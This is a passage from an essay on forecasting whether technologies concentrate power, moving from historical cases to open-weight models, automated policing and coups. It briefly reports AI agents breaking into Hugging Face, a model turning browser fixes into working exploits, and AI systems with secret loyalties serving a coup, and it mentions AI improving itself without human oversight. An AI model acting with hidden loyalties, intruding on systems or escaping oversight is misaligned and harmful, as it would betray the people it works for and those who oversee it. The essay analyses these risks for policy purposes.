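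Tetlock and colleagues scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event and 0 for none. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that didn't happen scored 0.81, and a perfect forecaster scored 0. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists easily beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that always gave the true average frequency, which no forecaster could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no difference. Errors about borders grew with distance in time about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

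A likely reason for the difference is that building a bomb takes many years and specific equipment, which specialists can watch for, while borders often move because of wars that haven't started when the forecast is made. Even the specialists overestimated how many countries would get the bomb, as Cold War forecasters had, though by less than everyone else did. Both specialists and non-specialists underestimated how many borders would change.

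Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, eleven of them nuclear specialists. They spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. The scale forced them to round any chance below 10% up or down, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Only five of the 42 nuclear questions had a positive answer after 25 years, and these concerned just three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also checked how easily luck could have changed the result. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had tested a bomb before 2022, and vanished if anybody had used a nuclear weapon in combat.

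Muehlhauser reviewed the older studies to decide how far his foundation should rely on its own long-range forecasts, and found that he could learn little from them. Most of his reasons also apply to forecasts about the six technologies. Orwell, Pool and the rest seldom gave probabilities, so readers cannot now tell their bold guesses from their confident predictions. Several had stronger motives than accuracy. Clinton wanted votes for a trade bill, and Goebbels wanted money and authority for his ministry. Nobody made rival forecasts of the same thing under the same rules. Muehlhauser also asked what a simple baseline would have scored. After 20 years, Filippo, Leavitt and Whisler, and Clinton would all have lost to somebody who predicted that the balance of power would stay as it was.

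### When competition makes effects predictable

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a theory of when technology's effects are predictable in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Historians who study a single invention usually find choices, accidents and politics at every stage. Dafoe accepted their findings but thought they depended on how closely one looks. Over longer periods and across whole groups of rival societies, he argued, competition removes many of the choices:

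1. A new technology makes some ways of organizing an army or an economy more effective than they were before.
2. Societies remain free to ignore it.
3. Those that ignore it grow poorer or weaker than their rivals.
4. They then copy the successful arrangement, or a stronger neighbour conquers or sidelines them.

He called this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. It implies that observers should be able to predict a technology's effects best where rivalry is fierce and the technology strongly affects who wins.

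Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt technology to avoid attack or coercion by others, and several of the cases fit. Nearly every government adopted breech-loading rifles within a few years of Prussia's victories. Ottoman sultans took up European guns, which decided battles, long before they took up printing, which did not. Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out for two centuries until American warships arrived in 1853, and twenty years later Japan had a conscript army. In Milner and Solstad's broader statistical analysis, adoption was faster in periods when power was spread more evenly among states, which they take to mean stronger competition.

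Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for the theory. They are the most powerful weapons ever made, and the Cold War was an intense rivalry, yet Sweden, West Germany and Japan could have built them and did not. A defender can say that American protection or calculations of national interest reduced the pressure on those countries. That is reasonable, but the theory could explain any outcome if its defenders can always say afterwards that competition was too weak. A fair test has to measure the competition first, as Milner and Solstad tried to do.

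The theory also predicts adoption better than it predicts victory. Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian, thought that armies respond to deadlier weapons by changing how they fight, for example by spreading out. The Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, expects this to continue, making future gains in firepower more likely to produce costly, indecisive battles than quick wins. If that is right, an observer could correctly predict that every major army will buy a weapon without knowing which of them will gain from it.

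Critics also object to determinism on political grounds. Dotson (2015) examined how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, drawing on many earlier scholars who regard determinism as antidemocratic. People who think nobody can stop a technology have no reason to debate it, and their silence helps make the belief true. Dafoe has answered that reformers need to know where competition will defeat them, so they can put their effort where it will last. Both points can hold, because people waste opportunities when they wrongly think a technology is inevitable and when they wrongly think they are free to change it.

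The theory is less useful for predicting who holds power inside a country. Competition pushed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to build nuclear weapons, but the power citizens had over their governments varied widely among these countries, both before and after.

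## What the precedents imply for classifying AI capabilities

Most people who apply the history of technology to AI want to know who will hold power inside a country or a market. Theories like Dafoe's help least with that question. Some people compare AI with one earlier invention. Others reason from cost, as Orwell did, or ask whose help powerful people will stop needing.

### How writers on AI use history

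Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), thought of Orwell's essay when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, looked to him like tanks because only a few giant companies had the expertise, data and money to build them. By August 2025 he was more hopeful, writing in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025) that the models might end up more like muskets, since more companies could make them and people could run compressed versions without a big company's servers.

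In his worst case, one or a few companies supply the models everyone uses. They could filter what users learn, record what users ask, and refuse to serve people they dislike, much as credit card companies already block some lawful businesses. In his better case, many different models run on people's own computers and spread skills such as programming. He compared this to the printing press breaking the medieval Church's near-monopoly on interpreting the written word. But princes took much of the power the Church lost, so the precedent is less encouraging than he implied.

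The historian Yuval Noah Harari was more pessimistic in his 2018 *Atlantic* essay, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, arguing that democracy had succeeded in the twentieth century under technological conditions that might not last. Automation could make many people economically irrelevant, and AI could let a dictatorship process information centrally, which the Soviet Union had done badly. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2021 that industrial economies had pushed elites towards democracy because elites needed educated workers and feared strikes and revolts. He argued that full automation would remove those pressures and give elites more to fear from voters who lived on welfare payments and wanted more. He offered this as a bet, since theories about the causes of democracy are hard to confirm.

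Von Knebel adds in his review that rulers who no longer need their citizens may still look after them. The Gulf monarchies depend on oil revenue rather than their people's labour, and they provide generous services without giving up power. He thinks regimes like these might be the most stable autocracies. Citizens would keep some leverage if their taxes still paid for wars.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses on coups rather than on concentration of power in general. Coups have always needed many people to take part or stand aside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could stage one without their cooperation if it had AI systems loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties that outsiders could not detect, or sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

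In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be an ordinary technology like electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to arrive because firms and governments had to reorganize around them. They would rather make society resilient than restrict AI to a few trusted organizations, partly because restriction would itself concentrate power.

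### Three ways of classifying

Many of the 29 forecasts scored earlier used one of these kinds of reasoning, which allows a rough test. Leavitt and Whisler appear twice because they argued in two ways.

| Reasoning | Forecasts that relied on it | Result at the first check |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to something earlier | Goebbels (radio and the press), Leavitt and Whisler (computers and scientific management), Pool (networks and print) | two partly right, one wrong |
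| Cost of the tool | Filippo, the radio amateurs, Orwell (three forecasts), Barlow, Clinton | one right, one partly right, five wrong |
| Whose cooperation is needed | Engels in 1878, Leavitt and Whisler, Lessig, Kalathil and Boas | one right, one partly right, two wrong |

The numbers are too small to rank the methods, and another scorer might move several entries. How each method fails is more informative.

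Resemblance to an earlier technology is a poor basis for classifying an AI capability, because the earlier technology's effects depended on particular conditions. Cheap printing helped to weaken a church in the German lands and helped an emperor run examinations in China, so "AI is like printing" could support the view that AI disperses power or the view that it concentrates power. Writers can also choose the precedent that suits their conclusion, and there are many available. Stanley, for example, compares language models with tanks, muskets, presses, reactors, solar panels and railways.

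In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) uses several precedents at once. He compares AI to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for the way it spreads. He notes that ordinary people soon got to use computers, the internet and mobile phones, while a few firms went on producing them. He adds that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its maker has released it. The nuclear comparison therefore fails on bottlenecks, the feature that matters most for the distribution of power.

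Orwell's rule looks more objective, but applying it requires choosing which cost to count. Training a leading model is very expensive, using one can cost almost nothing, and the chips come from factories that few companies could afford to build. These costs also change quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which compiles current and past prices for running AI benchmarks, finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. At that pace, a job that cost $1,000 would cost between $1 and $8 three years later. Muskets stayed about as hard to make for a century, so Orwell could call them cheap without the label going out of date. Yet the same paper reports that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Under Orwell's rule, the best AI at any moment is therefore still closer to a tank, though any given level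 of capability becomes more like a musket as its price falls.

Asking who stops needing whose cooperation takes more work:

1. Name the relation of power.
2. List what the stronger party needs from the weaker one, such as labour, taxes, information or obedience, and check whether the weaker party can really withhold it.
3. Estimate how much of that the AI capability could replace.
4. Find out who must cooperate instead, such as the people who build, repair and supply the machines.
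5. Look for a bottleneck that would let somebody shut the new arrangement down.

This method explains a good deal of the record, including McCormick's moulders, the tsar's garrison in 1917 and the Soviet troops who stayed in their barracks in 1989. But most of those explanations came after it was clear whose refusal had mattered, and some forecasts made with the method have been seriously wrong. Leavitt and Whisler, for example, expected that top managers would no longer need middle managers for information. Harari's point about dictators and information is the same argument applied to a whole country, and it could fail for the same reason, though Xu's study of China's police databases is some evidence that it may not.

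### Stanley's three signs in late 2026

Stanley proposed watching three things: whether training a good model remains an enormous project, whether people can run good models on their own hardware, and whether open models stay healthy. All three concern the relation between the leading AI companies and everyone else.

In *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, Stanley (2025) wrote that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost over $100 million to train, and that many people then expected a race like the Manhattan Project, with secret work and ever larger budgets. He thought this comparison was becoming less accurate because making models bigger had brought shrinking gains and the Chinese company DeepSeek had built strong models for much less money.

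He was right that it would get cheaper to match a given model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that each year developers need about a sixth of the computation they needed the year before to reach the same capability. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, having trained it with just over a quarter of the computation that went into GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimates. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, against GPT-4's 126. It came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, released about six months earlier, with roughly an eleventh of the computation, though the estimate of GPT-5's computation is speculative.

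Progress at the top did not level off, however. Stanley took GPT-5's release in August 2025 as confirmation that it had, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored nine points higher the following April. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was around $35 billion in today's money. Much of the spending is for serving customers rather than training, and some of it has nothing to do with AI, but very few organizations can compete on that scale.

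Running a model at home has become realistic. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Home models may lag further behind in everyday use, because developers often tune small models to particular tests. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 one such card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2, among the strongest open models of mid-2026. He founded a company in the field, and nobody can check his forecast yet.

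*What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (Stanley, 2025) gives the best reason to doubt that many people will run their own models. It points to email, which most people leave to a few large companies, and quotes Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging service Signal, who said that "people don't want to run their own servers". The comparison has limits, because a model on a laptop works alone and large companies cannot shut it out as they can a small mail server. Even so, most people may choose a large company's service for convenience.

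Open-weight models are models whose makers publish the trained parameters, so that others can run and modify them. Epoch AI measured how far they lagged behind the closed ones:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the open model with the highest score.
2. They looked back for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than that one.
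3. They averaged the gaps.

The average gap was four months, or eight points on the index, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous standard. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

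Other estimates are similar. The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, found in its cyber evaluations that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The true gap may be wider, because companies do not always release their best closed models, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

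A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a model only 3.4 months older, but it scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60. How much this matters depends on the use. A reporter can search ten thousand government documents with last spring's model, but a bank may need a newer one to defend itself against an attacker who has this month's.

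The supply of open models is another weak point, because the strongest ones on Epoch AI's list come from a few Chinese companies, any of which can stop publishing. Alibaba released the parameters of a large model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists its Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the following spring, as available only through the company's servers. Stanley (2025) observed in *Open vs. Closed* that DeepSeek published its models' parameters and training methods but not the data. Users could still alter the models, and the search company Perplexity retrained one to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. So far the open models support Stanley's hope better than training costs do, but that support depends on decisions that perhaps half a dozen firms could reverse.

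### Offensive and defensive weapons

Some people would rather influence which technologies get developed than classify existing ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and do not depend on central control. His examples included vaccines, air filtering, cryptography and secure software. Following his advice requires deciding which technologies are defensive, something governments have tried before.

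In February 1932 delegates from about sixty countries met at Geneva for the World Disarmament Conference. In April they agreed to identify specifically offensive weapons, so that they could abolish or limit those and leave each country able to defend itself. They gave the task to committees of military, naval and air experts. Britain and the United States, which had the largest battle fleets, called submarines offensive and battleships defensive, and several countries with weaker navies said the reverse. Britain would have counted the heaviest tanks as offensive but not the lighter ones its own army used. Germany wanted to classify as offensive the weapons that the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it to own. The experts never produced an agreed list, and Germany walked out in October 1933.

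The delegates were partly protecting their own arsenals, but the question of whether a weapon was offensive or defensive was also a bad one. A tank can lead an invasion or a counter-attack against one. Writers credit the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga with the remark that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. The answer depended on who would use the weapon, against whom and in what plan, so it could not be settled by classifying the weapon alone.

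The dispute over open models and hacking resembles the one at Geneva. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Three months after the break-in, Epoch AI reported that the next version of GLM had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. So whether the model helps attackers or defenders depends partly on how fast fixes reach users,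 which the browser's makers can change without changing the model.

### Machines in place of soldiers and police

The mass-army evidence applies most directly to AI that does the work of soldiers and police. Governments are still far from replacing most of these people. Von Knebel notes that armies already use automated weapons, as in Gaza, but doubts that drones will replace all military personnel in the near term. In September 2025, Stanley wrote for the ACLU about the beginnings of autonomous drone patrols.

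The power at issue here is a ruler's power over his subjects. A ruler needs people to fight his wars and control the streets. Most rulers already have long-range weapons that reduce the need for soldiers in war, so the more important change would be in policing and repression. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that even dictators depend on supporters who can desert them, and that a force of drones and robots that always obeyed would end that dependence.

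A simple model suggests that the danger arrives well before full automation. Suppose a ruler has 100,000 soldiers and police and needs the work of 60,000 to put down an uprising. He loses if more than 40,000 refuse, which is 40% of them. If machines take over half the work, he has 50,000 people left. He still loses only if more than 40,000 refuse, but that is now 80% of them. In general, the share that must refuse is

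*r* = *s* / (1 − *m*)

where *s* is the share of the force he can spare, here 0.4, and *m* is the share of the work that machines do. Once machines do 60% of the work, everyone else can refuse and he still wins. Real refusals spread from one unit to another, and machines would not catch doubts from the soldiers beside them, so the model may understate the change.

Automated armies also depend on people. If 500 engineers maintain the machines and hold the passwords, they can bring down the ruler or replace him. Advanced arms have not protected autocrats against military coups, and automation could make coups easier by leaving fewer people to win over. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that hacking an automated army gives the attacker control of it, whereas bombing an ordinary army only weakens it. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that outsiders audit military AI for hidden loyalties,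 and that developers train systems to refuse to help with a coup. An AI system that refuses unlawful orders might restore some of the check that soldiers provided. Power would then lie with whoever could rewrite the system's rules, as it lay with whoever could change the rules of Moses's parkways.

The end of conscription is a serious counterexample to the idea that people lose their rights when rulers stop needing them as soldiers. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and most rich democracies later did the same or cut their armies sharply, yet their citizens kept the vote. Rulers' need for soldiers may have helped people win rights that they can keep by other means, such as courts, parties, taxes and habit. But those countries still had human police and soldiers, who might have refused to enforce the cancellation of an election. Nobody has yet seen whether the other means would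 protect people's rights without human police and soldiers.

The best label for this capability is centralizing between rulers and subjects. The label applies at a horizon of about 20 years after many governments become able to suppress a mass protest mostly by machine, which has not happened yet. For autocracies, it has perhaps a two-in-three chance of being right, because the evidence on modern weapons points the same way and concerns the same kind of regime. For established democracies, the chance is closer to even. Earlier forecasts have a mixed record, so near certainty is not justified in either case. At 100 years, the evidence supports hardly any confidence.

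Several kinds of evidence would change the label. Researchers could compare autocracies that automated their police early with similar ones that did not, and find that protests succeeded as often in both. A ruler could order machines against a crowd and fail because the law required several independent officials to agree. Rebels could obtain autonomous weapons as easily as governments do. Von Knebel cites a forecast that armed groups outside governments will have such weapons within about two decades, and thinks this might give rulers a reason to appease their citizens again. He adds that weapons spread so widely would also reach people with worse aims.

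### A strong model on a personal computer

Precedents conflict over a capable model that runs on someone's own machine. By Orwell's rule it is decentralizing, because a graphics card costs less than many second-hand cars. It resembles both the personal computer and email, which point in opposite directions. Tracing cooperation gives a different answer for each relation:

| Relation of power | Precedent favouring the weaker party | Precedent favouring the stronger party | Label and confidence | Evidence that would change it |
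|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and AI companies | personal computers in firms | email | decentralizing, moderate | publishers stop releasing strong models, or few people run them |
| Citizens and autocratic rulers | printed pamphlets in Germany | imported weapons in poor countries | unclear | studies comparing places where people do and do not use such models |
| Smaller states and leading states | the spread of breech-loading rifles | Smith's wealthy armies | decentralizing, low | the lag behind the best models grows from months to years |
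| Employees and employers | software that let plant managers decide | the tomato harvester | unclear | data on who makes decisions and what they are paid |

If such models come into wide use around 2030, the first check on these labels falls around 2050.

The case for the top row is fairly strong. Once a user has downloaded a model, the company that made it cannot see what they ask it offline, raise its price or cut them off. The captured rifles that Engels described needed ammunition, but a downloaded model keeps working without further supplies from its maker, and nobody can recall it. Its owner will still need new chips in time, and most of the best come from one Taiwanese manufacturer. The computer scientist Raffel (2025) argues in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* that giving people small models of their own would partly counter big companies' ambitions to automate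 labour. His proposal would help people more as users of those companies' models than as workers, because an accountant with a good model at home can still lose her job if her employer has one too.

Whether open models help citizens or autocratic rulers more depends on what each side lacks. A dissident who asks a local model about forbidden history leaves no record with a provider, much like Morozov's listener to Radio Free Europe. But she already had other ways to learn it, and most of the students Chen and Yang studied did not look for censored information. A poor autocracy may gain more, because reading everybody's messages used to take a large staff of censors, and a free model could do much of that work. Like imported weapons, open models could spread power among states while concentrating it within some of them. Governments will usually have more computers than their critics, which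 is a reason to lean towards expecting rulers to gain more, but not strongly enough to label open models as centralizing.

### The objection that AI is too new

Many readers will object that a machine able to think, plan and improve itself has no useful precedent. Every earlier tool needed a person to use it, but an AI system may be able to operate itself. Speed is another problem for the comparison. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They ask readers to imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the pace, with President Kennedy answering the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes.

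Institutions did much to determine whether the six technologies concentrated power, and they would not speed up as much as the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. If events had moved ten times as fast, diplomats would have had a little over two years to agree on it. Horizons of 20 and 100 years make sense only if people have about that long to adjust.

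A common reply is that people have felt this way before. *One World or None* expressed the same feeling about the bomb. Makrehchi lists upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and concludes that societies eventually absorbed each one into new institutions. His list is weak evidence, because a society that failed to absorb a shock would not have survived to serve as an example. He accepts that AI carries small risks of unprecedented outcomes, even if its typical effects are predictable.

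A better reply is that the question about cooperation applies even if AI resembles no earlier technology. In 1964, long before any machine could police a street, Mumford worried that automation would remove the people who might disobey. The question also has an answer for a machine that acts on its own, provided someone has chosen what it obeys. If it obeys nobody, the objection holds, because none of the six technologies could pursue aims of its own, and we can learn nothing from their history about a contest between people and machines.

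AI's novelty also weakens the hopeful precedents more than the alarming ones. In the hopeful cases, garrisons changed sides, conscripts bargained for rights, and courts and parliaments had decades to adapt. If AI replaces soldiers and gives institutions less time, those cases become less reassuring, while a ruler's reasons for wanting to do without his people stay the same. How far to discount the hopeful precedents depends on how fast AI is advancing. Makrehchi suggests watching whether systems improve their own training without human oversight, and whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. In tests with simulated data, Epoch AI could detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months, so its index could give early warning of a speed-up, but it does not measure how far rulers still depend on persuading people to follow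 orders.
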